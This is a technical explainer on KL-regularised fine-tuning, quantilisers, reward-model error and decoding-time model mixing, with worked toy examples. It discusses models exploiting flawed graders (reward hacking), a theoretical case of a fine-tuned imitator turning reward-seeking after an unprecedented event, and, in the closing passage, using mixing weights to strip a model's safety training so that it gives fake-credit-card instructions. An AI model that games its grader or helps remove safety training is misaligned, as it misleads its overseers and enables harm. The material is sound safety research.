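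For an ordinary language model this guarantee is nearly empty, because the network gives every text some positive probability. The useful limits concern behaviours that are rare but possible. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r(x)/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and so does its average, Z. Since π*(x)/π0(x) is exp(r(x)/β)/Z, it follows that

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(x)/π0(x) ≤ exp(R/β)

Adding up the outputs in a behaviour gives the same limits for the behaviour as a whole.

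Because of the lower limit, finite rewards never remove a behaviour entirely. In the toy case at β = 0.1, the "about 0" probability of the wrong answer C is more exactly 1.4 in a million. A service that answered the question a billion times would give C about 1,400 times.

Reducing a behaviour's probability from 1% to one in a billion requires its reward to be about 16β lower than that of the usual outputs. That gap is 16 points at β = 1 but only 0.8 at β = 0.05. A small β therefore makes it easy to suppress behaviour with a low reward, and just as easy to promote behaviour whose reward is higher than it should be.

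The upper limit can be very loose. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, it is about 485 million, but D's probability rises by a factor of only 986. A pass/fail reward has a much tighter limit. If a fraction P of the base model's outputs pass, Z is at least P · exp(1/β), so no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/P, however small β is. But on a problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts, a wrong answer that the checker mistakenly accepts can still become up to 100,000 times as likely.

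### What a rare behaviour costs in KL

Developers often describe a fine-tuned model by its KL divergence from the base model, as if a small number meant that little had changed. Suppose a behaviour has probability q under the base model and p after fine-tuning. The cheapest way to make this change multiplies every output in the behaviour by p/q and every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The divergence is then

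KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

For a one-in-a-million behaviour that becomes an even chance, this is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats

| Probability after fine-tuning | KL if it starts at one in a million | KL if it starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 20.7 |

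Khalifa and colleagues set a KL target of 6 nats in their Paris experiment, which is almost enough to raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to a 50% chance. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer to begin with, reaching 50% would take only 3.5 more nats, because the required KL depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. That logarithm is weighted by p, the behaviour's probability after fine-tuning, so occasional misbehaviour requires very little KL. A model can raise a one-in-a-million behaviour ten-thousandfold, to 1%, with less than a tenth of a nat.

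Averaging the divergence over prompts hides even more. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a behaviour that had a one-in-a-million chance on that prompt before fine-tuning, the divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.014 nats.

It also takes only a small difference in reward to make a rare behaviour common. If outputs with a one-in-a-million behaviour score 13.8β more than the rest, which is 0.69 points at β = 0.05, the tilted distribution gives that behaviour a probability of one half. A reward model that overrates one strange kind of answer by that much will produce this result.

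### Quantilisers

Conditioning on an event that has probability q under the base model multiplies each behaviour's probability by at most 1/q. This is because the behaviour's conditional probability is the probability that it and the event both occur, divided by q, and they cannot both occur more often than the behaviour occurs at all. Conditioning the toy model on a reward of at least 1 raises D's probability by a factor of 3.1, compared with 986 for tilting at β = 0.1.

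Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design called the quantiliser on this limit. She was concerned about systems that maximise an incomplete objective. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A q-quantiliser ranks outputs by reward and samples from the top fraction q of the base model's probability, keeping the relative probabilities within that fraction. In the toy case with q = 0.1, the top tenth is made up of D, which has a base probability of 0.001, and 0.099 of the probability of the tied answers A and B. The quantiliser therefore gives D 1% of the time and is right the other 99%.

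Since no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the same factor limits the expected value of any cost that is never negative:

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost under the base model)/q

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantiliser is at most ten times that from the base model, even if nobody knows how to measure the harm. The quantiliser also has the highest expected reward of any distribution that gives each output at most ten times its base-model probability. This is because it raises the probability of the highest-reward output to that cap, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

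If q = 0.1 and there are no ties, the quantiliser's KL divergence from the base model is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. It gives a behaviour that has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model a probability of at most one in 100,000. A limit of 2.3 nats on KL divergence offers much less protection, since another model within that limit could engage in the same behaviour 20% of the time.

MIRI also contrasts quantilisers with satisficers, which accept any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantiliser will rarely build one if that action is rare in the base distribution.

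The cap limits risk only relative to the base model. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model and q is 0.01, each decision may carry a risk of one in 10,000. The factor also compounds over separate decisions, so choosing ten successive actions with q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this compounding, but it requires a base model that produces useful plans. If only one plan in a billion works, q has to be about one in a billion too, and the cap then allows a disaster to become about a billion times as likely.

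In an exchange about risk-averse AI on Forethought's newsletter, one participant described training a quantiliser as an open problem. Sampling from an approximate quantiliser is easier. A program can draw 100 outputs and return one of the best ten at random, which makes no output more than ten times as likely as in a single draw.

### How errors in the reward enter the posterior

Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, r(x) = v(x) + e(x). The exponential of a sum is a product, so the model that is optimal for the proxy is the ideal model tilted a second time, by the error:

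π_proxy(x) ∝ π_ideal(x) · exp(e(x)/β)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the true reward lost this way. In the toy case, D's true reward is 0, so the grader's error is 2 on D and 0 on the other answers. At β = 0.5, the second tilt gives D an extra factor of 55, which lowers accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the factor is 485 million, so almost no correct answers remain under the flawed grader, although a perfect checker would remove almost all the wrong ones at the same β.

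They summarise the result as reward hacking that grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β, but their formula also allows for milder outcomes. The loss is the negative covariance, under the ideal model, between the true reward and exp(e/β), divided by the average of exp(e/β). The damage therefore comes from high scores for bad outputs. If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the covariance is zero and nothing is lost at that β, however large the errors are.

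Monteiro Paes and colleagues also analyse averaging several reward models, a common defence. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Suppose ten reward models score the toy answers and only one overrates D. D's average score is 0.2 instead of 2, and at β = 0.1 its probability is about one in a million. If all ten make the same mistake, averaging changes nothing. Models fine-tuned from the same base are likely to share mistakes, which limits how much averaging helps.

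The general guarantee for small errors is weak when β is small. It limits the loss to a constant times the typical size of the error under the base model, but the constant can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, which is more than 10¹⁸ in the toy case at β = 0.1.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a reward above t falls as t grows. A tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential, and light otherwise, as in the normal distribution.

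Their central theorem says that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model, then for any target reward and any positive KL budget, however small, some model meets both. The proof constructs such a model by picking a high threshold t, raising the total probability of outputs with a reward above t to c/t, and scaling down everything else. The expected reward then rises by roughly c or more. Here is what a rise of 10 costs with two different tails:

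| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL if the tail falls as 1/t³ | KL if the tail falls as e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence required for the same gain. The model has to produce the extreme outputs less often, and although they were rarer to begin with, the divergence depends on that rarity only through its logarithm. With the exponential tail, that logarithm grows as fast as the reward, so the divergence stays near 10 nats.

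The proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence from the base model stays close to zero. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence keeps average quality close to the base model's, so the higher proxy reward brings no real improvement.

When the reward has a heavy tail, the posterior also does not exist. The average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and the KL-regularised objective has no maximum. A model with a limit on output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards do have a maximum, but if that maximum is high enough, the model can still behave much as the theorem describes.

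The penalty works better when errors in the reward have light tails and are independent of quality. The factor exp((v + e)/β) then splits into exp(v/β) for quality and exp(e/β) for error, so fine-tuning tilts the base model's distribution of quality exactly as it would without errors. Suppose quality and error are both normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, mean quality rises by 2 and mean error by 8, with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model. Error accounts for most of the increase in reward, but mean quality still rises without limit as β falls.

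This theorem holds only for tails that fall faster than every exponential, although Kwa and colleagues state it for all light tails. With an exponential tail, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough. The theorem also requires independence, which they include in their discussion but not in the formal statement.

They give an example of what can happen without independence. Let quality again be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the reward be exact except for outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Strong selection then picks middling outputs with lucky errors, and average quality levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the middling range.)

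Limited evidence suggests that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and found roughly normal scores. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Ordinary selection gains far more reward per nat.

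Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation. Light-tailed reward errors that were independent of quality would not cause this, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophe, but it can introduce other errors. Clipping a trading system's rewards, for example, can give a ruinous loss the same penalty as a large one. Hard conditioning can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality returns to the base model's as the required proxy reward rises, if errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has a somewhat lighter tail. A quantiliser with a tiny q can therefore gain nothing, although its expected cost still obeys the 1/q limit.

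### Penalising large ratios more heavily

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(x)/π0(x), which is why a huge ratio on a rare output costs so little. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and takes the logarithm afterwards:

D₂(π‖π0) = ln Σ π(x) · ( π(x)/π0(x) )

Higher orders give large ratios still more weight. The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as the order approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as the order goes to infinity. A quantiliser limits this largest ratio.

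Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to 1% requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but an order-2 Rényi divergence (D₂) of 4.6 nats. In the heavy-tailed example, moving to the higher threshold reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but increases D₂ from 11.5 to 18.4 nats. A standard inequality explains the difference. If rewards have standard deviation σ under the base model, expected reward can increase by at most σ · √(exp(D₂) − 1), so a fixed limit on D₂ bounds the gain whenever σ is finite.

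*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that grows more slowly at large budgets. It assumes that the probability of a reward more than t from the average falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. A θ of 2 describes normal-like tails, and a θ below 1 allows heavy ones. The gain in proxy reward is then at most of order D^(1/θ), where D is a Rényi divergence of any order above 1. For best-of-n, the corresponding limit grows as (ln n)^(1/θ). Both results limit the gain in proxy reward, but neither guarantees better outputs. The assumption also excludes tails that fall as a power of t, like the 1/t³ in the example.

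A Rényi limit leads to a different optimum. At order 2, if the budget is too small to put everything on the top-scoring outputs, the best model is

π(x) ∝ π0(x) · max(r(x) − t, 0)

with t chosen to use up the budget. In the toy case, t = 0.5 gives a model that is right 99.1% of the time and gives D 0.9% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.14 nats. The tilted distribution at almost the same distance was right 85.5% of the time and gave D 9.4% of the time. A larger budget would push t towards 1 and let D take over here too. The new formula also gives up the property that made exponentials natural for a Bayesian, since two rounds of training no longer have the same effect as one round with the summed reward.

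Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on a small reward model's scores, which they raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping the sign. This keeps the ranking of outputs the same but makes extreme scores far more extreme. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off.

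The same pattern appeared in a more natural test, where a model learned to exploit a reward model's weaknesses by producing strings of tokens that were often nonsense as text. But β was the same for every order, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi runs therefore had a stronger penalty as well as a different one, and some of their stability may come from the extra strength.

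### When the base model only imitates someone trustworthy

All these limits are relative to the base model, which imperfectly imitates the people who wrote its training text. Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a fine-tuned model close to the base model does not ensure that it behaves like those people.

Training a base model on a person's behaviour makes KL(person‖base) small, but a small divergence in this direction is compatible with the base model sometimes doing things the person never does. If the person never does X and the base model does it 0.5% of the time, KL(person‖base) is only 0.005 nats. If a fine-tuned model does X 10% of the time, KL(fine-tuned‖base) is 0.21 nats, but KL(fine-tuned‖person) is infinite.

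The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It assigns prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person it imitates behaves, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. Every hypothesis H has a variant that acts like H until some unprecedented event occurs and then pursues reward as effectively as possible. H and its variant make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before the event can favour one over the other.

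If the variant needs a program 20 bits longer than H's, it keeps about a millionth of H's weight, so after the event the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of around one in a million. A fine-tuned model can then adopt that policy with a one-time increase in KL divergence of about 14 nats, even if the person would never act that way.

More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL budget grows just as slowly.

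The theorem is about an idealised imitator that no one can build. To test whether real models share the weakness, the team fine-tuned Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a conversation. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed total KL budget. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and continued silence added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

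GPT-3.5 judged the base model's transcripts better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the same total KL budget, empty replies became no less frequent with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat one. This supports their advice to monitor the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

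They also infer that Mixtral overestimates how often people behave like this. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that so many real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. This inference is shaky because the figure applies to a behaviour that the fine-tuned model produces every time. If the model fell silent in only half the conversations, 10 nats would be enough even if the base model did so only once in two billion.

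The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's premise that reward-maximising policies are simple to describe, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is simple, but not because it is optimal. The theorem also proves only that a harmful policy exists within the KL budget, and training still has to find it. Learning from sampled outputs often misses one-in-a-million behaviours, which protects developers for now, but better training methods would weaken that protection.

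However, the theorem applies to a KL budget for the agent's whole lifetime, and the budgets used in practice are far larger. A chatbot allowed even one nat per conversation has a total budget of a million nats after a million conversations.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of base model. Suppose three hypotheses about the person being imitated remain plausible, and they give action X probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero. A Bayesian imitator averages these probabilities, so X remains possible. A pessimistic imitator uses the lowest, so X becomes impossible. The lowest probabilities for all actions add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

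As long as the pessimistic imitator's plausible hypotheses include the true description of the person, it never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any model within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. If the person takes an action once in a million times, a limit of 6.2 nats still allows a model to take it half the time, so the firm guarantee covers only actions the person never takes.

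### Searching for rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it. As training succeeds, bad outputs appear less often and improvement slows down. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, turn the Bayesian machinery on this problem with a method called RePULSe. They define a second target by tilting the current model towards low rewards:

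σ(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(−k · r(x))

Suppose a bad output has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −5, while every other output has a reward of about 5. With k = 1.5, the bad output makes up 77% of σ. A separate network learns to sample from σ, and training then lowers the main model's probability of the outputs it samples, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. The separate network minimises the forward KL because missing a kind of bad output is worse here than sampling a few harmless outputs.

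In the clearest test, a small model, DistilGPT2, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

They also trained models of 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe again gave a better balance between the rate of very low-scoring outputs and the average penalised reward. By the identity for J, a higher average penalised reward means a model closer to π*, so the method gives up some closeness to the posterior to make bad outputs rarer. RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack with optimised prompts, though this test covered only ten prompts.

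Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe's advantage to depend on training for long enough. RePULSe needs twice as many samples per update, so it makes half as many updates from the same total number of samples, and with weaker KL penalties the standard methods were still ahead when training ended. They also warn that the separate network learns to produce harmful text and would be dangerous if someone stole a capable version. More fundamentally, the search relies on the same reward as the rest of training. In the toy case D has the highest reward, so a search for low-reward outputs would avoid it.

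## Changing the strength of the condition after training

A model trained at one β has the strength of the condition built in. If it turns out too cautious or starts to exploit the reward, its developers have to train it again with a different β. To leave the choice open until the model is in use, developers can train it on text labelled with ratings and later ask for a chosen rating, or they can mix the base and fine-tuned models while generating.

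### Training on labelled text

To train a rating-conditioned model, developers score a large collection of texts, put each score in front of its text, and train the model to predict the next token as usual. A user who wants highly rated text starts the prompt with a high score. The score conditions the output as any other prompt does, without rejection sampling.

Suppose developers label many of the base model's answers in the toy case with the flawed reward model's scores. If training works perfectly, a request for a score of 1 produces only A and B, because C scores 0 and D scores 2. The model is then always right, unlike π* at any β. But a request for 2 produces only D, so the user has to know to ask for 1 instead.

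Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) popularised the method in *Decision Transformer*, which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. They trained a model on recorded play, with each action preceded by the total reward the player went on to collect. To use the model, one states a target total, lets it act, subtracts the reward it earns from the target, and repeats. The model matched or beat the best methods of the time for learning from recorded data. In 2022, Scott Emmons and colleagues got similar results on most of a set of simulated movement tasks with a much smaller network that wasn't a transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that the labels probably matter more than the architecture.

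When outcomes depend on chance, requesting a high total selects lucky gambles, as conditioning on reward generally does. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) proposes labelling behaviour with its average result rather than its actual result. In the earlier example of a gamble that pays 3 or −3, the risky action would be labelled 0 whether it won or lost, and a request for 1 would produce the safe action. To separate luck from choice, the method has to learn how the environment behaves.

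### Labels in pretraining and fine-tuning

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used labels from the start of training. They trained small models on 3.3 billion tokens, with each sentence or line of code marked as good or bad depending on whether its reward passed a threshold. The models could therefore learn from bad text without imitating it when asked for good text.

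The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The labelled models did about as well on tests of language understanding but were worse at writing code, and their text was somewhat less varied. Reward-weighted training reduced unwanted text only slightly and weakened general ability more.

Introducing the labels earlier in training reduced unwanted text. On a task about not revealing personal information, the unwanted-text score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in roughly the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also tried KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but left it out of the comparison because they couldn't get competitive results from it. The experiments therefore don't show that labelled pretraining works better than well-tuned RLHF.

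*SteerLM* (2023) brought labels to chatbot fine-tuning, with separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity that users could set themselves. Human and automatic judges preferred its responses to those of many RLHF models of the time. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version in which a 13-billion-parameter model learned from human annotations to predict nine attributes. That model then rated existing conversations, and a 70-billion-parameter model learned to respond given those ratings.

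Training of this kind has no penalty for leaving the base model, and the prior is in effect whatever text the developers labelled. When the researchers behind *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM, their model drifted far from its starting point. The original method also doesn't ensure that responses have the attributes the user requested, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, trains the model towards a target that Bayes' rule supplies:

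P(x | attributes) = π0(x) · P(attributes | x) / P(attributes)

Here the likelihood is a reward model's estimate of the probability that a given response has those attributes, so defining it doesn't require an invented coin toss.

The most ambitious successor so far is Mancelle-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the good-or-bad label with 844 features from a sparse autoencoder. During pretraining, the model received some of the features that the next stretch of text contained and some that it lacked.

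An ordinary language model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text comes next, so whoever writes the prompt can influence that inference. Mancelle-3B receives its features through a separate channel that the prompt cannot alter. It was trained on less than 5% as much text as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a conventional model of similar size, but was about as steerable and much more robust to adversarial prompts.

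### Asking for a moderate rating

In an online essay, an AI safety writer argued that conditioning on ratings is better than RLHF for current language models. RLHF with a weak penalty trains the model to remove any variation that lowers the score, while a rating-conditioned model is still trained to reproduce the full range of text that received the requested rating. This is useful when someone wants several different suggestions. A user can also request a score that people regularly reach, which creates less incentive to exploit the raters' mistakes than requesting the maximum would.

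The argument about variety depends on the reward. With a pass/fail reward, π* also keeps the base model's relative probabilities among passing outputs, so labels have no advantage in the target distribution. They may still have an advantage in training, because learning from a fixed set of texts prevents the feedback loop that makes common answers increasingly common in reinforcement learning.

The writer conceded that performance tends to be worse, because learning the full distribution for every rating is harder than learning to score well. Requesting high ratings still exploits the raters to some extent, and variety seems less valuable for an agent that acts in the world. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* identifies another weakness. Conditioning on success barely changes a model's behaviour when its choices have little influence on whether it succeeds.

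Developers can raise performance gradually by requesting outputs with a moderate rating, labelling them, training again and then requesting a slightly higher rating. No single request is extreme, but the selection compounds, so two rounds of selecting the top tenth leave the top hundredth of the original distribution.

Hubinger and colleagues like the control over the exact level of reward, which they compare to quantilising, but warn that a user can easily make the dangerous mistake of asking for a reward much higher than any in the training data. In the toy case, no answer scores 3, so conditioning on a score of 3 means dividing by zero, and Bayes' rule gives no result. The network will still produce an output, but its training does not determine what that output will be.

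This sometimes works well, as in the Atari game Seaquest, where Chen and colleagues got higher scores by asking for more than the best recorded player had achieved. With a capable model, though, it might mean asking for behaviour that nobody has seen or checked. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider this method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly.

### Mixing the base and fine-tuned models

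Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, change the strength of a model that has already gone through ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, DeRa, raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 − λ and the fine-tuned model's to the power λ, then multiplies them. If the fine-tuned model is exactly π*, then

π0(x)^(1−λ) · π*(x)^λ = π0(x)^(1−λ) · [π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z]^λ = π0(x) · exp(λ · r(x)/β) / Z^λ

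Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels Z^λ. The result is the base model tilted with strength λ/β instead of 1/β, which is the optimum for a penalty weight of β/λ. The calculation requires neither the reward nor Z. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Values in between weaken the fine-tuning, and values above 1 strengthen it.

In the toy case, λ = 2 should turn the optimum for β = 1 into the optimum for β = 0.5. With these exponents, the product is π*(x)²/π0(x):

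| Answer | Base model | π* at β = 1 | π*²/π0 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, common) | 0.30 | 0.524 | 0.915 | 0.716 |
| B (correct, unusual) | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| C (wrong) | 0.679 | 0.436 | 0.280 | 0.219 |
| D (fools the grader) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.018 |

The last column matches the earlier figures for β = 0.5. A developer with a test set could try other values of λ without training another model, and would find that accuracy peaks near λ = 3.2. At λ = 10 the mixture matches the optimum for β = 0.1, where D dominates.

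A real fine-tuned model differs from π*, and mixing with λ above 1 magnifies the difference. Suppose training has wrongly raised the ratio of A to B from 15 to 60. At λ = 2 the ratio becomes 60²/15, or 240. At λ = 0.5 it is 30, so weakening the fine-tuning also reverses part of the error.

Mixing can also strengthen a label. If a model has learned to write text labelled as good, its probability for a text x with the label, divided by its probability without the label, is proportional to P(good | x). Raising this ratio to the power λ counts the label λ times. If the label triples one text's probability relative to another's, setting λ = 2 multiplies that relative probability by nine.

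### Adding rewards

Suppose developers have fine-tuned two copies of the same base model at the same β, one for reward r₁ and the other for r₂. By the same algebra,

π0(x)^(1−λ₁−λ₂) · π₁*(x)^λ₁ · π₂*(x)^λ₂ ∝ π0(x) · exp( (λ₁ · r₁(x) + λ₂ · r₂(x))/β )

so the mixture is the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards. In the toy case, one copy could learn from the flawed reward model and the other from the reviewer who spotted D's trick. Mixing them with both weights at 1 gives the same result as two successive rounds of training, but the developer can still change the reviewer's weight afterwards.

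Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine models in a similar way in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. With three objectives weighted equally, their method improved overall reward by 12.8% over averaging the models' parameters. They also combined three models of different sizes that other developers had tuned for safety, coding and general preference.

### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

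The formulas apply to whole outputs, and rescaling the outputs' probabilities to sum to one is as infeasible as calculating Z. In practice, a program mixes the two models' probabilities for the next token, rescales those, draws a token and repeats. This method ignores how promising the possible continuations are at the new strength.

Suppose the base model begins a proof with a bold method half the time and a routine one half the time. Half the bold proofs score 2 and half score 0, while every routine proof scores 1. At β = 1, π* weights each method by the average of exp(r) over its continuations, which is 4.19 for the bold method and 2.72 for the routine one. Mixing with λ = 2 squares these averages, giving 17.6 and 7.4, so the model chooses the bold method 70% of the time.

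At the new strength, the correct weights are the averages of exp(2r), 27.8 and 7.4, so the model should start boldly 79% of the time. Squaring an average gives less than averaging the squares, and the gap grows with the variation in reward among the continuations. Squaring is exact only for the last choice in a text, because nothing follows it.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives an exact formula for the error when the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the text. The optimum then raises every text's probability to a power. For example, two next tokens might be equally likely, but one has a single possible continuation and the other has ten equally likely ones. With a power of 2, squaring the next-token probabilities keeps the two tokens equally likely, but squaring the whole-text probabilities makes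 the first ten times as likely as the second. A method that uses only next-token probabilities can't distinguish the two tokens.

The error from mixing token by token can be large. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiplied GPT-2's probabilities for completions of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find physicists who were also authors. They scored 200 completions both as whole texts and token by token, then compared the scores with GPT-2's probabilities after a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The correlation with these probabilities was 0.958 for whole-text scores and only 0.090 for token-by-token scores. Mixing by token favoured "a great guy" over "Carl Sagan" because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt.

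This was one small test with an old model. The distributions of a base model and its fine-tuned version may also differ less than those produced by two different prompts. Chan and colleagues correct the error with sequential Monte Carlo. On tasks such as writing database queries and sorting words, accuracy was usually higher when the approximation to the product of two models was closer.

### Results with mixed models

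Token-by-token mixing can still be useful. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a summarising model at β = 0.1, then used mixing to imitate strengths from β = 0.2 down to 0.01 and trained separate models at those strengths for comparison. Another language model judged the summaries, and the mixtures did about as well as the retrained models. The original penalty proved too strong under both approaches. But when the researchers tested how often each model gave the better of two summaries a higher probability, the gap between mixtures and retrained models widened as λ rose above 1. Mixing also doubles the time and memory needed for generation, so they suggest using it to find a good strength and then retraining once.

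Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, tested λ = 2 on four models that they had fine-tuned with DPO. Here are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

| Model | Fine-tuned model | Mixture at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 36.3% |

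The two larger models also improved on a second chat test, but the two smaller ones got worse, so a strength that helps one model can harm another.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the mixture, so that only one model has to run instead of two. They started from a small reasoning model and a version of it that other developers had trained further on mathematics. At λ = 1.5, the new model solved 41% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for the original and 37.5% for the further-trained version, and its answers were shorter than either's. At λ = 10, the answers were shorter still, but accuracy fell back to 30%.

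*DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to image generators, where a single fine-tuned model stands in for models trained at other strengths.

Anyone who controls λ can also weaken a model's safety training. Liu and colleagues prompted mixtures based on Zephyr-7B with the question of how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1 the response advised against it, and at λ = 10 it still advised against it but began to lose coherence. At λ = 1/6 the response disclaimed support for crime and then gave a general overview, and at λ = 0 it gave instructions.
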